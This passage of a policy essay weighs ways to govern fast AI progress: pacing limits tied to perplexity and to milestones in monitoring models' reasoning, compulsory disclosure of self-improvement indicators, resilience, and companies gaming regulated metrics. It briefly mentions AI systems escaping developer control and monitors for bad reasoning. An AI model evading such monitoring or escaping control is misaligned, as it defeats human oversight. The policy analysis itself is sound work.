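Supporters of pacing want developers to slow down, or stop at an agreed point, until people can measure and control what they are building. The best argument for this comes from the trigger formula, because better tests and faster regulators can shorten the lag, but only slower progress can lengthen the doubling time. If the doubling time went from 3.6 months back to seven, the trigger for a nine-month lag would rise from 28 hours to 66. Today's models haven't reached 66 hours, so governments would regain time they have already lost.

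InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development and for independent evaluators inside AI companies, with public support from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. A November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, looks more like a trigger. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that no developer would cross until researchers reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools now used to look for bad behaviour in a model's written reasoning.

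Pachocki's reason is that new abilities have appeared without warning as perplexity fell. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could make a burst of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring probably won't keep up.

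So far the proposal has an indicator, but Pachocki did not give the first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody knows how developers would measure the milestone or who would verify it.

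The indicator also has a serious gap, because it leaves out training after the pretraining stage. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over that period METR's time horizon grew roughly a hundredfold, mostly because of this later training, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of the growth. A METR staff member quoted there, writing in a personal capacity, still prefers perplexity to compute as a basis for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Pachocki lists the omission of later training stages among the measure's weaknesses, which is why the "other measurements" in his proposal matter so much.

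A pause could also delay useful work. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that automated research could strengthen safety research and the defence of critical infrastructure. A company or country that stops alone may also fall behind, which is presumably why Anthropic tied its pledge to having a lead. These objections are strong against a pause by one company but weaker against a common limit with a stated way to lift it. Such a limit would require competitors to trust each other's measurements.

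### Compulsory indicators of research acceleration

OpenAI also argues that AI companies should have to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. The international standards it proposed in September would combine shared measurements with rules on human oversight that set off an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI stressed that it was not proposing licences or compulsory approval of models before release.

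Disclosure has a low *F*. If progress turns out to be steady, companies lose a little secrecy, but the public still gets a good record of that progress. If progress is accelerating, governments find out sooner, which shortens the lag for every other measure. Companies that publish voluntarily are now at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged that its perplexity figures give competitors a clearer view of where it stands. A legal duty would remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to publish.

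PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a harder problem, raised by Microsoft's AI chief, that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. This matters less for a trendline, because a regulator can compare each company with its own past, as METR did at Anthropic, provided the company keeps its method fixed or recalculates old figures when the method changes.

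Publishing an indicator doesn't protect anyone by itself. Anthropic's doubled pace was public by early November, but no law required anyone to respond. Compulsory disclosure is therefore most useful when the measurement triggers a required action, and the review that OpenAI proposes would be a modest one.

### Resilience on any trendline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend policies that depend less on forecasts. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that experts disagree so deeply about AI's future that governments should favour measures that help across many possible outcomes. Above all, they recommend building resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Bengio and colleagues' examples of resilience measures include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able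 to respond to new threats.

A hospital that repairs its software is safer from human attackers even if AI stops improving. If that benefit alone justifies the cost of the repairs, *F* is zero or negative, and under the decision rule the government should pay for them at any *p*, without first settling which trendline AI is on.

The trendline still affects how fast the work must go. A five-year programme to secure hospitals would finish in good time if progress levelled off, but very late if horizons double every three months. Resilience is also easier to build against familiar harms, such as cyberattacks, than against a system that escapes its developer's control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, which would leave more time to adapt. That won't reassure people who expect runaway acceleration inside a few companies, but they have no reason to oppose the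 work. Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, told Marketplace that now is the time to prepare.

### Waiting for firmer evidence

A good argument for waiting is that rules written too early can lock the wrong measure into law. The EU chose its compute threshold before reasoning models showed how much a system could gain from extra computing after training. If a government had written a law around FrontierMath in 2025, that law would now rely on a saturated test.

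The evidence of acceleration is also thin in places. METR's estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on the choice of analysis and on evidence that outsiders can't examine. A costly rule based on the central figure could be a response to a measurement error. A patchwork of hasty laws also causes problems. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Megan Stokes of the Computer and Communications Industry Association warns in CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* that conflicting state laws will hurt startups. That worry applies less to audits and safety frameworks, because the heaviest duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

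Waiting makes sense for expensive measures that are hard to reverse, as long as better evidence will arrive in time. Much of the missing evidence is inside companies that have no duty to publish it, so a government that wants to wait has good reason to require disclosure. It should also use the time to draft its response. Otherwise it will face the two-year lag in the bottom row of the trigger table, and will have needed to act when horizons were still a few hours or less.

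### Gaming a regulated indicator

Any indicator tied to penalties gives companies a reason to manipulate it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A developer could end a training run just below a compute threshold, or move its effort from pretraining to later stages if regulators watch perplexity. It could test a dangerous ability half-heartedly. It could also pick the most convenient of several defensible methods, which is harder to call dishonest. If the threshold is a twofold speed-up, a company whose true speed-up is 2.1 can get below it with an analysis that lowers the figure by 5%. METR's own range for Anthropic was far wider than that.

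This is a good objection to a single threshold that triggers every duty at once, but it is weaker against duties that grow gradually. If a company must report more often as its speed-up rises from 1.5 to 2 and beyond, understating the figure by 5% gains it very little. Several indicators are also harder to manipulate than one. A company that moved its research out of pretraining to improve its perplexity record would probably show faster gains in time horizons, and possibly a jump in spending on other kinds of training.

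Regulators can also punish false reports instead of high values. New York's law largely does this. Its fines apply to large developers that fail to file, mislead the state, conceal incidents or break their own safety frameworks. Reporting a very capable model is not an offence. But fining companies for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to promise less. A firm with a vague framework is less likely to be fined than one with a precise trigger, unless officials also set a minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

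Independent testers can reduce the problem by running new tests that the developer hasn't seen, though they would still need access to unreleased models. Commercial interests also help, because a developer that may want to look slow to a regulator still wants to look fast to customers and investors. CBS News reports that Anthropic, for example, registered to sell shares to the public in November. Officials could compare what a company files with them against what it tells the market. Outsiders could do this only if the filings were public, and in New York the incident reports won't be.
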